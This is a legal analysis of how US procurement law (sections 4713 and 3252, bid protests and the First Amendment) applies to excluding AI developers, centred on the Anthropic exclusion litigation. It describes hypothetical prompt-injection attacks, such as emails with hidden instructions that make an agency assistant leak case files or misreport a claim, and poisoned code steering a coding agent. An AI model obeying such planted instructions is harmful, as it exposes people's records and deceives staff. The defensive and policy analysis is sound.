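Lin relied on a case about notice that a unanimous D.C. Circuit panel had decided nine days before her ruling. The case concerned Hesai, a Chinese maker of lidar, the laser sensors many self-driving cars use to measure distance. In January 2024 the Defense Department put Hesai on a public list of "Chinese military companies", which Congress had ordered the department to keep. The department gave Hesai no advance notice, none of the unclassified evidence and no meaningful chance to answer, according to 观察者网's *一审判决被推翻！禾赛科技告赢美国国防部* (2026).

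The panel held that this violated the Fifth Amendment. The label hurt Hesai's reputation and automatically disqualified it from some federal contracts and financial support, and together these harms gave it a right to be heard. The government argued that hearing from Hesai would have made no difference, but the panel refused to assume that when Hesai had never had the chance to respond. Still, it left the listing in place for national security and foreign policy reasons, and ordered only that the department hear Hesai before making a new final decision.

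Lin saw "no principled basis" for treating a section 3252 designation differently. She thought a hearing would have been useful, since Anthropic could have corrected the department's mistaken belief that the company could alter a deployed model. She also found no urgency. The department decides when to deploy a new version, so its worries about future versions could wait for an exchange of letters.

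In September the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on the section 4713 exclusion. Anthropic received the notice on March 4 and the department's supporting materials on March 19. It responded, and Hegseth denied reconsideration on June 3. The majority found no due process violation because the need to move quickly justified hearing from Anthropic after the exclusion. It also held that any error in the notice required by section 4713 was harmless by then. Bot Mutiny reports that the company, having "already mounted a failed challenge", could not show that an earlier hearing would have helped.

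The decision is consistent with *Hesai*, because Hesai had no hearing and Anthropic eventually got one. But it leaves the 30-day notice requirement with little force. An agency can exclude a developer, hear its objections afterwards and reject them, and the missing notice will be harmless by the time a court rules. An official who has already announced a decision is also harder to persuade than one who is still making it. However, Hesai won its case and stayed on the list, so winning an argument about notice may not help a company much immediately.

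The department's plan to keep using Claude weakened the claim of urgency. In its request to suspend the designation, Anthropic stressed that the department wanted to keep using Claude for up to six months while forbidding other contractors to use it, according to a summary of the D.C. Circuit case. The government could fairly answer that the military can't immediately stop using a tool it has in operation, even one it distrusts. That explains the long phase-out, but not why the department couldn't have given Anthropic 30 days' notice and planned the phase-out in the meantime.

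An agency would usually have an even harder time claiming urgency over a jailbreak. If someone is hijacking the benefits office's email assistant today, the office can switch it off tonight without using section 4713. The remaining decision, about future purchases, can normally wait a month. The claim of urgency would be stronger if dozens of contractors were running the same assistant inside their own products and some refused to turn it off.

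Notice would also help more in such a case than it might have helped Anthropic. The developer might point out that the testers attacked an old version, or that the agency had left a filter disabled. It might also send a fix within the 30 days, since Anthropic needed only 18 days for its new filter after the June export order. The developer can't repair a flaw it doesn't know about, and if the agency worries that describing the attack in a notice might help other attackers, it can send the details privately.

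### How much risk a milder measure must remove

Under section 4713, an agency must determine whether less intrusive measures are reasonably available to "reduce" the risk. Read literally, this would make it almost impossible to exclude anyone, because some filter will always stop some attacks. An agency might instead say that a milder measure counts only if it eliminates the risk. No measure does that for prompt injection, so the requirement would never protect a developer.

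The sensible comparison is between the risk left after the milder measure and the risk left after exclusion. Exclusion leaves some risk too, because the agency will probably replace one language model with another.

Suppose the benefits office receives 1,000 malicious emails a year. Its current model follows the instructions in 8% of them, causing 80 leaks, and the best alternative follows 2%, causing 20. The office could instead keep the current model and have an employee approve every outgoing message. This would prevent more leaks than switching models only if the employee caught more than three quarters of the bad messages. Catching 90% would leave eight leaks, but an employee who got bored and caught only half would leave 40.

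The office could do both and expect about two leaks a year, assuming the employee again catches nine in ten. A government lawyer would say this makes exclusion necessary, since it removes three quarters of the remaining risk. A developer's lawyer would say that eight leaks a year may already be tolerable, and that the agency can't use a power meant for national security to make every small improvement. The dispute is then about how much risk the agency can accept. The statute doesn't set a limit, and judges are likely to defer to the agency if it has actually considered the question.

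The burden of a measure also matters, because the measure has to be "reasonably" available. If the assistant sends 400 messages a day and each takes a minute to check, approval takes nearly seven hours of staff time a day. That may be justified to protect the records of people hiding from violent relatives, but it would be absurd for a tool that confirms appointments.

### The alternatives

An agency has at least nine options short of an exclusion.

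| Measure | What it helps with | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the model's access to data and tools | A hijacked model can leak or damage less | It can still give its user a misleading answer |
| Filter what goes in and comes out | Blocks many known attacks | New attacks get through, and the filter stops some harmless work |
| Require human approval | Stops harmful actions that a person can recognize | Reviewers get tired and can't easily see what the model left out |
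| Patch or retrain the model | Makes known attacks much less effective | New attacks may work, and the agency usually depends on the developer |
| Withhold authorization to operate | Keeps the model off a particular system | Other systems that use the model |
| Set FedRAMP conditions | Improves a cloud service for every agency that uses it | Copies that run outside that service |
| Issue a cybersecurity directive | Makes civilian agencies take the same precautions | National security systems |
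| Write security terms into the contract | Commits the supplier to testing, reporting and repairs | The terms can't make a model immune |
| Don't buy the product | Keeps the model out of that purchase | Subcontractors, and the weaknesses of whatever the agency buys instead |

Limiting access is often the most effective of the less severe measures, and the agency can do it without the developer's help. The benefits office's assistant is dangerous because it reads mail from strangers, can open case files and can send messages out. If the office removes any one of these abilities, an emailed instruction can no longer make the assistant send a file to a stranger. Limiting only its ability to send mail would not prevent other harms, such as a hidden instruction that might make it falsely tell a caseworker that an applicant had withdrawn a claim.

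Human approval works best when the harmful action is visible. An employee will notice a reply with twenty case files attached, but can't tell that a summary left out a warning without reading the original document. Filters are good at stopping known attacks, but a foreign intelligence service can write a new one and test it privately. Retraining changes the model itself, but newly designed attacks have worked on retrained models too.

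Withholding authorization is a stronger step but still much less severe than exclusion. Before an agency runs an information system, a senior official must accept its risks in a decision called an authorization to operate. The official can keep a model out of a system that holds case files but allow it in one that publishes office hours. The developer keeps its other government business and is not labeled a threat to national security. The official also assesses the whole system, including its permissions and filters, which is a better way to judge the risk of prompt injection than assessing the developer.

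FedRAMP, the federal program that certifies cloud services for government use, could set conditions for many agencies at once. It might require a provider to test every new version for prompt injection and report successful attacks. Without such conditions, a certified service can securely deliver a malicious email to a model that then follows the instructions in it.

Cybersecurity directives fit the problem better in one respect, because the Department of Homeland Security can issue them in response to a vulnerability alone. It could, for example, order civilian agencies to disconnect AI assistants from outside email until the flaw is fixed. But a directive isn't always a milder measure, and the one against Kaspersky was almost as severe as an exclusion.

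Contract terms can deal with what the agency can't control itself. A useful clause would give the developer a deadline for fixing serious flaws, make it disclose known jailbreaks and let the agency reject a new version that tests badly. A clause promising that nobody will ever hijack the model would be worthless, because no developer could keep it. In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, Congress directed the Defense Department to develop a security framework for the AI that contractors supply. That helps a developer argue that a less severe measure is reasonably available, though a framework that hasn't been put into practice is less convincing than terms that contracting officers already use.

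In March 2026, the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, proposed a standard AI clause that would, among other things, let agencies use a product for any lawful government purpose. That would address the Defense Department's problem with Anthropic's usage restrictions, but it wouldn't make any model harder to hijack.

### "Mitigation is available" and "there is no complete fix"

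A developer facing exclusion would argue that some combination of these measures is nearly always available, and for most office work that is true. For example, a model that drafts letters from text an employee pastes in doesn't need access to a mailbox or case files, or the ability to send anything.

The argument is weaker when the risky permission is the whole reason for buying the product. A coding agent has to read other people's code, run programs and change files. An agency can confine it to an isolated machine and have engineers review its work. But an attacker who hides instructions in a code library may want only a subtle flaw in the finished software, of the kind reviewers miss. If they have to check every line as closely as they would a stranger's code, the agent may save them little time.

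Less severe measures, such as limiting a model's permissions, are also harder to enforce further down the supply chain. An agency can set permissions on its own systems but may not know that a subcontractor three tiers down has connected a model to its email. It can write rules for the main contractor to pass down the chain, but checking that everyone obeys is difficult. An exclusion is easier to check, because finding out whether a company uses a certain model is simpler than finding out whether it has configured the model safely.

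No one has a complete fix for prompt injection, so the government would argue that every less severe measure leaves some risk. But the replacement model carries that risk too. The lack of a complete fix is a reason to exclude one developer only if its model remains much more vulnerable than the alternative after the agency has taken ordinary precautions with both.

This is also why the D.C. Circuit's acceptance of a "clean break" may not apply to jailbreaks. The agency would still have to limit the replacement's permissions, filter its mail and supervise what it sends, so exclusion would not avoid the "delay, expense, and uncertainty" that concerned the majority. But a court could defer to an agency that concluded otherwise, particularly during a military conflict.

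An agency can protect itself with little effort by recording, for each alternative, what officials considered and why it was not enough. Lin's main complaint about the finding was that the department had not done this. The D.C. Circuit accepted less, so a fuller record should satisfy that court too.

In some cases, an agency could honestly find that no less intrusive measure is available. Suppose several defense contractors use the same coding agent on weapons software. Attackers hijack it in 30% of tests and its closest competitor in 2%, with the same isolation and review in place for both. The developer has known about the main weakness for five months and says it will not retrain the model. The agency has asked the contractors to disable the affected feature, and they have replied that the agent is useless without it. An official could reasonably make the finding on those facts. If the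 developer then releases a version that attackers hijack in 3% of tests, the finding will no longer be true, and the agency should lift the exclusion without waiting for its annual review.

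## Bid protests and court review

How an agency keeps a model out determines who can challenge the decision, and where. If an agency head formally excludes a developer under section 4713, the developer can go directly to the D.C. Circuit. If the model scores too low in an ordinary purchase, the remedy is a bid protest, which normally only a bidder can bring. AI developers often sell to agencies through a reseller or main contractor, which is then the bidder, so a developer may find it easier to challenge a formal exclusion than a lost sale.

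### Petitions against a formal exclusion

41 U.S.C. § 1327 bars nearly all review, including bid protests, of section 4713 exclusions, FASCSA orders, and the actions agencies take to carry them out. The only exceptions are the petition to the D.C. Circuit and disputes under existing contracts, so a contractor whose contract an agency ends can still claim the money it is owed.

A party has 60 days to petition after the agency notifies it. For a FASCSA order, the official must notify "any source named in the order", according to the U.S. Code. A developer named as a source can petition even if it sells only through others. But a main contractor that has built its product around the excluded model is not the named source, and it can't protest when the agency carries out the exclusion. The contractor might be able to petition if the agency notified it too, but that is unsettled.

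The D.C. Circuit must overturn an exclusion that is arbitrary, unconstitutional, beyond the agency's statutory powers, procedurally defective, or without substantial support in the record. These are close to the usual grounds for challenging a federal agency, but the record consists of the information that the official "relied upon". Judges normally see everything the agency considered, including evidence against its decision. Read literally, the rule would let an official leave out a test in which the model did well. The developer can protect itself by sending its own test results to the agency when it replies to the notice. If the official ignores them, the developer can prove it sent them and argue that the decision was arbitrary.

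The developer may not see all of the record, because the government gives classified information, and some intelligence and law enforcement material, only to the judges, who can never release it to the developer. If an intelligence agency wrote the attacks used in a test, the developer might learn that its model failed without seeing any of them. It would then struggle to show that the testers had attacked an old version or switched off a filter.

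Anthropic's case also shows how long a developer may have to wait. The company petitioned on March 9, 2026, and two days later asked the court to suspend the exclusion. It presented evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to a summary of the D.C. Circuit case. The judges refused to suspend the exclusion and called the legal questions "novel and difficult" in their order (reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). The court sped up the case but still took 200 days from the petition to decide it. This is the only known decision on a section 4713 petition.

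The 60-day limit is awkward for a product that changes every few months. If an agency excludes a developer in March over a weak model and the developer releases a much stronger one in August, it is too late to challenge the original decision. The developer could ask the agency to reconsider and then petition against a refusal. Anthropic may have done something similar. On June 24, three weeks after Defense Secretary Hegseth refused to reconsider, the D.C. Circuit joined a second petition to Anthropic's first. It is unclear whether a refusal always starts a new 60-day period.

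### Challenges under section 3252

Section 3252 also restricts bid protests, but that did not stop Judge Lin from reviewing the designation of Anthropic and setting it aside. The restriction covers actions taken "under such authority". An article in Lawfare argued that even if those words are read broadly, Anthropic could sue on at least two grounds. It could argue that the department had exceeded its authority under section 3252, in which case the restriction would not apply. It could also bring constitutional claims, relying on *Webster v. Doe* (1988), in which the Supreme Court allowed a dismissed CIA employee to bring such claims even though Congress had left such dismissals to the agency's director.

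A company that loses one purchase because of section 3252 would have a harder time getting court review than Anthropic, which was challenging a designation that affected all its business with the department. A complaint about a single lost contract is much closer to an ordinary bid protest, the kind of case Congress meant to restrict.

### Iron Bow and the Chinese-owned printers

An agency can also reject a product over supply chain risk without using either statute. A bidder can then file an ordinary protest with the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which is part of Congress and makes recommendations that agencies nearly always follow, or with the Court of Federal Claims, which can issue binding orders.

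In 2017, before FASCSA existed, the Social Security Administration was buying printers for its offices and had told bidders that it would assess the supply chain risk of the apparent winner. The factors it could consider included foreign ownership, the supplier's security programs and the location of its factories. If it found the risk unacceptable, it would move on to the bidder with the next lowest price.

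Iron Bow Technologies was the apparent winner, offering printers made by Lexmark. Three Chinese investment firms owned Lexmark, and the agency found that two of them had links to the Chinese government. A former Chinese trade official was the managing partner of one, and the state's Academy of Sciences had invested in the other. The agency rejected Iron Bow's offer.

The GAO dismissed Iron Bow's protest on September 12, 2017, and the company sued the next day. The Court of Federal Claims first sent the case back for the agency to consider an agreement in which Lexmark had accepted security conditions from the Departments of Homeland Security and Defense. After reading the agreement, the agency concluded that the Chinese government's stake was larger than it had realized, and rejected Iron Bow again.

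Judge Lydia Griggsby ruled for the government in *Iron Bow Technologies, LLC v. USA* in January 2018 and explained her reasons the following month. Griggsby (2018) rejected the government's argument that judges could not review the agency's risk assessment, but she reviewed it under a standard she described as "highly deferential". Iron Bow had to show that the decision had no reasonable basis or broke procurement law.

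Under that standard, the agency did not have to prove that China controlled Lexmark. The owners' connections to the Chinese government, together with evidence of Chinese cyberespionage, were enough. Iron Bow objected that nobody had reported a security vulnerability in the printers. Griggsby answered that the agency could reasonably worry about future risks because the contract would last several years.

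A better argument for Iron Bow was the agency's own finding that using Lexmark printers did not increase the risk in the short term. The government explained that the printers already in its offices dated from before the Chinese purchase of Lexmark. Griggsby found no evidence that this was true of all of them, but she upheld the decision because the risk could grow as Lexmark made large numbers of new printers for the agency.

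She also refused to consider four of Iron Bow's declarations, because they had been prepared for the lawsuit and the agency had never seen them. An AI bidder should therefore give the agency its security tests before the agency decides. Iron Bow appealed but dropped the case in April 2018, leaving a competitor with the $37 million contract, according to Bloomberg Law's *Iron Bow Abandons China Spying Risk Appeal* (2018).

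The ruling would help an agency that rejects a model for being easy to hijack. If an agency can reject printers with no known flaw, it should be able to reject a model that has failed a fair test. But the Social Security Administration was worried about who owned the supplier, so the case doesn't establish that exploitability alone is a supply chain risk. An agency making an ordinary purchase may not need to establish that, because it can list resistance to hijacking as a security requirement in the solicitation without mentioning supply chain risk.

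### What makes protests succeed

Protesters do better when they point to a specific mistake than when they ask a judge to weigh a risk differently. Iron Bow's main success was getting the agency to consider the security agreement, though doing so didn't change the result.

A claim of urgency can also fail in an ordinary purchase. In *GovCIO, LLC v. United States* (2025), two companies protested after the Internal Revenue Service gave Iron Mountain a no-bid contract to scan tax returns. The agency said that a presidential order on digital payments had created an "urgent and compelling need". The companies argued that the record didn't support this, and the Court of Federal Claims rejected the agency's justification, as Pillsbury's *Executive Orders Don’t Trump the FAR* recounts. The case suggests that an agency can't skip a competition just by citing a White House priority, though it did not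 concern national security, where judges defer more.

A protester generally has to show both that the agency made a mistake and that the mistake hurt the protester's chance of winning. Pillsbury describes another case, *National Energy Security Operations, LLC v. United States*, in which the Court of Federal Claims found that the Department of Energy's errors did not justify overturning a $128 million award.

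### Why a developer may be unable to protest

The Social Security Administration distrusted Lexmark, but Iron Bow was the bidder and brought the case. When Iron Bow gave up its appeal, Lexmark had no bid of its own on which to base a protest. An AI developer that sells through other companies has the same problem, and a 2025 ruling by the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from the Court of Federal Claims, has made it harder to avoid.

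The case began with a National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency contract for managing and analyzing images. The agency wanted one company to build both a data repository and computer vision tools, which use AI to find things in images. Percipient.ai sold a computer vision product but could not build the repository, so it did not bid. After CACI won the contract in 2021, Percipient asked the agency and then CACI to consider its product. Percipient eventually sued, arguing that the agency had ignored a law that favors commercial products over custom development.

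The full Federal Circuit ruled seven to four against Percipient. Only an "interested party" can protest, and Hughes (2025), in *percipient.ai, Inc. v. United States*, defined this as an actual or prospective bidder with a direct economic interest in who gets the contract. Percipient had argued for a broader definition when an agency breaks a procurement law, but Judge Todd Hughes replied that a phrase should not change its meaning partway through a sentence. The definition comes from a 1984 law that also governs protests at the GAO, so a developer cannot avoid it by protesting there. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2026 (Bleicher, Broder and colleagues, 2026, *Supreme Court Declines Review in Percipient.ai*).

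In 1991, a House committee considered the problem that AI developers now face. It worried that overly restrictive requirements "may sometimes go unchallenged" when main contractors have no reason to protest. It proposed letting some potential subcontractors protest them at a board that then heard disputes over computer purchases. Critics warned that more protesters would complicate and delay purchases, and Congress did not adopt the proposal. Hughes took this history as evidence that Congress meant to bar subcontractors from protesting.

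The committee's concern is even more relevant to AI models. A reseller that carries several models can respond to a demanding security test by offering a different model. It loses little by switching and may not want to sue an important customer. The developer of the rejected model often has no right to sue, even though it has a strong incentive to.

A developer can reduce this problem by bidding directly, if it can do everything the contract requires, or by persuading the reseller to protest. Direct bidders have also had some success challenging broader policies. In *Acetris Health, LLC v. United States* (2020), the Federal Circuit let a company sue over the government's interpretation of a trade law, partly because that interpretation would have excluded the company from later purchases on which it was likely to bid. A developer that regularly sells directly to agencies might make a similar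 argument about a government-wide security test.

How an agency buys AI can also affect whether anyone can protest. Agencies often buy technology through task orders (individual jobs under a larger contract), and Congress has restricted protests over these. The trial court had dismissed Percipient's case partly because of that restriction, and the full Federal Circuit did not reconsider the point. The Defense Department also uses "other transactions", flexible agreements that are exempt from many procurement rules. One judge has concluded that the Court of Federal Claims is "the de facto forum" for protests over them. According to Arnold & Porter (2025), he found no sign that Congress meant to exempt these awards from review. Other judges of that court don't have to follow his ruling, and in his opinion he invited Congress or the Federal Circuit to settle the matter.

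### A minimum score for prompt injection

Suppose the benefits office wants to buy an assistant that reads incoming mail and searches case files. Its solicitation (the document that tells bidders what to offer) says that testers will send each assistant 2,000 emails containing hidden instructions. An assistant fails if it follows the instructions in more than 100 emails (5%). A reseller offers an assistant built on a developer's model, and it follows the instructions in 180 emails (9%).

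If the reseller thinks a 5% limit is unreasonable, it should protest before bids are due, because the Court of Federal Claims normally rejects complaints about a solicitation's terms from bidders who could have raised them by then. The GAO has a similar rule. The reseller would have to argue that the limit restricts competition more than the agency's needs justify. In a GAO case described by Pillsbury, Marvin Test Solutions made this argument about the minimum screen size for a handheld device that tests aircraft weapons systems.

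The benefits office could defend its limit by showing how it chose the number, for example by estimating how many malicious emails arrive each year and how many leaks its staff could catch. Judges usually let agencies decide how much security they need. The reseller would have a better chance if the solicitation did not define "follow", because two testers could then score the same assistant differently.

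After losing, the reseller could protest how the agency applied the test, but it would have to show that correcting the error could change the result. Suppose the testers had accidentally switched off a filter that was part of the offer. If the filter would have stopped 60 of the 180 successful attacks, the assistant would still have failed, because 120 would have succeeded. If it would have stopped 90, the assistant would have passed, and the reseller would have a strong case.

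An exact limit makes mistakes like this easier to prove. The Social Security Administration defeated Iron Bow's claim that it had used unannounced criteria partly because it had reserved broad discretion over how to assess risk. An agency that sets a 5% limit gives up some of that discretion, but it can defend a rejection more easily because it applies the same number to everyone.

If the agency head formally excludes the developer under section 4713 because of the same 9% score, the developer can petition even though the reseller made the bid. It can argue that a stranger's email is not a supply chain risk, and that a poor score in one system does not justify keeping its model out of every purchase covered by the exclusion. It can also cite the agency's own test as good evidence that a less intrusive measure was available, since a minimum score keeps weak models out of sensitive systems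 without excluding any company. The agency could answer that its test covers only the products it buys directly, while contractors may be using the same model in work for the agency.

| | Protest before bids are due | Protest after losing | Petition against an exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can file | A company that plans to bid | A losing bidder that could have won | The excluded developer |
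| Where | GAO or Court of Federal Claims | GAO or Court of Federal Claims | D.C. Circuit |
| What the challenger must show | The limit is stricter than the agency reasonably needs | The agency broke its own rules or acted unreasonably, and this affected the result | The exclusion was unlawful, for example because a milder measure was available |
| What happens meanwhile | A GAO protest usually delays the award | A prompt GAO protest usually stops work on the contract | The exclusion stays in force unless the court suspends it |
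| What the challenger can win | A changed requirement | A new test or evaluation | An end to the exclusion, but no guarantee of a sale |

The two approaches can overlap, because section 4713 lets an agency reject a source for scoring too low on a supply chain risk factor. The bidder can't protest the rejection if the agency head has made the required written findings. Otherwise, the rejection is an ordinary evaluation decision, which the bidder can protest. A bidder rejected for a low score should ask right away which kind of decision it received, because a protest may be due within days.

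### Why a low score is easier to defend than an exclusion

To reject the assistant for its score, the benefits office needs a reasonable requirement that it has announced in advance and applied to every bidder. It doesn't have to show that prompt injection meets the statutory definition of supply chain risk or that national security requires the exclusion, and it doesn't have to notify Congress. The requirement also avoids much of the problem of singling out one developer, because any model that scores above 5% fails.

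Agency heads also have a general duty under 41 U.S.C. § 1326 to assess the supply chain risk "posed by the acquisition and use of covered articles", and then avoid, reduce, accept or transfer it. The word "use" gives the government some support for treating attacks after delivery as a supply chain matter. For an ordinary purchase, though, it matters more that Congress expected agencies to manage such risks routinely, without a formal exclusion each time.

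Relying on a minimum score risks leaving a bad requirement unchallenged. An agency might set a poorly designed test that one developer's models always fail, while resellers switch to other models instead of protesting. The developer could lose years of sales without a judge ever examining the test. A formal exclusion does more damage, but the agency must give reasons for it, and the developer can contest them in court.

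A developer has some protection if officials repeatedly reject it for reasons they hide. In *Old Dominion Dairy Products v. Secretary of Defense* (1980), the D.C. Circuit held that the government violated a company's due process rights by denying it contracts over alleged dishonesty without telling it about the accusation. A low security score is not an accusation of dishonesty, so the precedent would rarely help a developer whose model failed an announced test. It would help more if contracting officers were privately telling one another that the developer could not be trusted.

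## Free speech limits and pretext

An exclusion can meet every condition in section 4713 and still be unlawful because of the official's reason for ordering it. The First Amendment bars the government from punishing a company for its speech, even when choosing suppliers. Judge Lin and the D.C. Circuit both applied this rule to the exclusion of Anthropic but disagreed about why the Defense Department acted.

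An agency might want to exclude an AI developer for what it says, for the contract terms it refuses, or for what its product does. A benefits office, for example, can't exclude a developer because its chief executive wrote in a newspaper that the office relies too much on AI. If the developer won't let the office use its model to guess from applicants' social media posts who is lying, the office can generally buy from someone else to get a product that does what it needs. If strangers can make the model leak case files, an exclusion has to satisfy the statutes but normally raises no free speech issue.

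These reasons are hard to separate in practice because a company that refuses a term usually explains why. In his public statement of February 26, Dario Amodei gave Anthropic's final refusal of the "all lawful uses" clause and made an argument about what AI can safely do. Defense Secretary Hegseth announced the exclusion the next day, but the timing alone could not show whether he was reacting to the refusal or the argument.

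### How Judge Lin found retaliation

Under the Ninth Circuit precedents that bind Lin, a company claiming retaliation must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from continuing to speak, and that the speech was a "substantial motivating factor" in the response. The government must then prove that it would have done the same thing even without the speech. The Northern District of California emphasized that proving the government *could* have done so isn't enough.

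The government argued that Anthropic's statements were not protected because they were part of a contract negotiation. Lin disagreed, citing *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018), in which the Supreme Court recognized that bargaining between a union and a government can involve matters of great public concern. She thought the limits on military AI were also a matter of great public concern.

The government did not dispute that its actions would discourage speech. In one outside brief, 38 employees of major AI companies warned of a chill on professional debate about the technology's dangers. In a second, trade associations for government contractors said their members feared similar treatment.

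Lin relied mostly on what officials had written to determine their motive. Hegseth's post attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "Silicon Valley ideology". Emil Michael's risk memorandum, a formal department document that is harder to dismiss as bluster, complained that the company had "opted to publicly spat" with the department and had been hostile in the press. Lin called these passages direct evidence that speech had motivated the decision.

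The government replied that it would have found the same risk if Anthropic had refused the clause without commenting publicly. Lin was not persuaded. The department's lawyers had said they feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever its contract said, so by their account signing the clause would not have removed the risk. The department had also praised the company while the two bans were already in force. The record contained no mention of a supply chain risk until the press was covering the dispute.

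Her point about the lawyers' argument shows that the government's position was inconsistent, but it is weak evidence of Hegseth's motive. His February 24 ultimatum was about the clause, which suggests the refusal mattered a great deal to him.

### How the D.C. Circuit majority found none

The D.C. Circuit majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech and that the exclusion was serious enough to count as retaliation if the speech had caused it. But it saw "no causal connection between the two", as quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). In the majority's view, the department excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term that the department considered essential to national security.

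The majority pointed out that Anthropic had called for limits on AI since its founding, and that the department had taken no action against it throughout 2024 and 2025. In January 2026 Amodei published a long essay calling for safeguards on AI-powered weapons in democracies, but the department kept negotiating and acted only when the talks broke down. The majority gave little weight to the insults in Hegseth's post, which also complained at length about the refused clause. Judge Henderson did not reach the free speech question because she thought the statute did not authorize the exclusion.

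The January essay is the majority's best evidence, because if public criticism of military AI had provoked the department, one would expect it to have reacted then. Lin could answer that the essay was about AI in general, while by late February Anthropic was publicly criticizing the department's own demands. President Trump and Hegseth both accused the company of trying to "strong-arm" the military. Lin took "strong-arm" to mean public pressure, since the private emails had been polite, but it could just as easily mean holding out on a contract term.

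According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that the majority overlooked the department's own words, including Hegseth's phrase "defective altruism".

### Where the two rulings differ

The courts worked from somewhat different records. Lin considered sworn statements and emails from outside the department's official record, which courts in her circuit often allow for constitutional claims. A challenge to a section 4713 exclusion rests mainly on the information the official relied on. But the difference in records can't explain the whole disagreement, because the department also gave Michael's memorandum as its factual basis in the D.C. Circuit case. The majority's free speech passage, as Reason reproduces it, discusses Hegseth's post but not the memorandum's complaints about the press, which are the evidence that least fits the majority's account.

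The courts also reviewed different actions. Lin considered the two social media posts together with the section 3252 designation, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the section 4713 exclusion. A refused contract term can explain why the Defense Department stopped buying Claude, but it can't easily explain why Trump banned Claude from agencies with no role in national security, or why Hegseth told military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit treated the posts containing those two measures as background.

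On causation, both courts asked what had changed before the department acted. The majority pointed to the breakdown in talks, since Anthropic's advocacy was not new. Lin pointed to the public dispute, because the restrictions had existed well before it. The department had begun insisting on the clause only the previous autumn, so the conflict over the restrictions was fairly new, which supports the majority's account. But the two sides argued over the clause for months before anyone mentioned a supply chain risk, which favors Lin's.

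The government probably would not have excluded Anthropic if the company had not refused. It is less clear that a quiet refusal would have led to an exclusion rather than an ordinary decision to buy from someone else. Lin required the government to prove that it would have excluded Anthropic even if the refusal had been quiet. The majority found no causal link to speech, so it never reached that question.

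### Whether refusing a term is protected

The D.C. Circuit's result depends on treating the refusal of a contract term as separate from speech. Arguments from some of Anthropic's supporters would make that harder. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance (2026) argued in a brief to Lin's court that the government had imposed "unconstitutional conditions outside relevant contracting". Under the unconstitutional conditions doctrine, the government may set terms for the work it pays for but may not use them to control what a company says elsewhere. For example, a city can require a printing firm to print the city's leaflets as written, but it can't require the firm to stop printing leaflets for the mayor's opponents. The argument works well against Hegseth's attempt to cut Anthropic off from contractors' unrelated business, but less well against a clause about how the department may use its own copy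 of Claude.

Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make*, proposes another argument based on *303 Creative LLC v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not force a web designer to create wedding websites with messages she disagreed with. A developer could argue that training a model to follow written values is also expression, and that the government therefore can't force it to train those values out. But a vendor can usually avoid changing its model by declining the sale. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act came much closer to forcing Anthropic to create something. Neither court ruled on this argument.

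In the D.C. Circuit, fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic and one, by Joel Thayer, supported the department. In his response to Lin's ruling, Thayer accepts that a company "may criticize the government and decline its business", but objects to one that stays in a critical military role while reserving a say over lawful uses. Without some such distinction, any supplier could turn a commercial dispute into a free speech case. For example, a truck maker that refused to deliver spare parts could publish an essay about peace and then claim that the Army canceled its contract because of it.

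Lin's ruling does not go that far, because she accepted that the department could choose another vendor. But she was troubled by how far the government's position might extend. At the July 30 hearing in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, which Parloff (2026) live-blogged, the court asked whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the President would violate the First Amendment. The government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

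### The Pickering test

Courts give the government more freedom when it acts as an employer or a customer than when it regulates the public. In *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), a school board had fired a teacher for writing to a newspaper to criticize how the board handled money. The Supreme Court weighed the teacher's interest in speaking against the board's interest in running its schools, and ruled for the teacher. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Court extended this approach to independent contractors, ruling on the case of a trash hauler who had criticized the county that hired him.

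Under the Pickering test, a contractor must show that it spoke on a matter of public concern and that its speech helped motivate the government's action. The government can then win by proving that it would have acted anyway, as in an ordinary retaliation case. It can also win if its interest in working effectively outweighs the contractor's interest in speaking.

That second defense could matter in a case about model security. Suppose a developer publishes a blog post complaining that the benefits office has switched off an important filter, with enough detail to help an attacker. The post is about a matter of public concern. Even if the office admitted ending the contract because of the post, it could argue that it can't work with a supplier that exposes weaknesses before the office has had time to fix them. A court might well agree, but it should be much less sympathetic if the developer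 reported the problem privately first and published only after the office had ignored it for months.

Lin held that the Pickering test did not apply to Anthropic's case because the government had used its power as a sovereign, not just as a customer, when it tried to cut the company off from other businesses and made a public example of it. The government's lawyer conceded that the test covers only decisions about contractual relationships. Lin added that Anthropic would also win under Pickering, because the measures went far beyond what was needed to address a hypothetical risk that the company might poison its model. The D.C. Circuit majority found no causal connection, so it had no competing interests to weigh.

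A section 4713 exclusion based on jailbreak susceptibility would probably be closer to a customer's decision, because it covers only the agency's purchases. The developer would argue that, unlike an ordinary decision not to buy, the exclusion also reaches subcontractors and publicly marks the developer as a security risk. No court has settled whether these effects take the exclusion outside the Pickering test.

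### Lin's evidence of pretext

A stated reason is a pretext if officials give it to hide their real one. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because it was contrived. A developer can therefore challenge an exclusion by showing that the security reason was a pretext, even without a free speech claim.

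Lin began with the order of events. Hegseth called his decision final on Friday, February 27, but its entire factual basis was in Michael's memorandum, dated the following Monday. The only earlier document was a vendor's background report on the company, dated two days after Hegseth's ultimatum, and it contained no evidence of the risks he later cited.

The government, citing *Biden v. Texas* (2022), answered that officials may have a preference before they study a question. Lin noted that the agency in that case had spent six weeks reconsidering an issue it had already studied. One business day is a very short time to reach an independent conclusion about a supplier the department had used for years.

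She also relied on the threat to invoke the Defense Production Act. Invoking that law would have meant that Claude was essential to national security, yet days later the department called its developer a danger to national security. Lawfare reported that the administration had apparently dropped the threat by the time Hegseth announced the designation. A product can be essential and its supplier dangerous, because a supplier is most dangerous when a customer depends on it. But it makes little sense to compel a company to build military software if you believe the company would secretly sabotage it.

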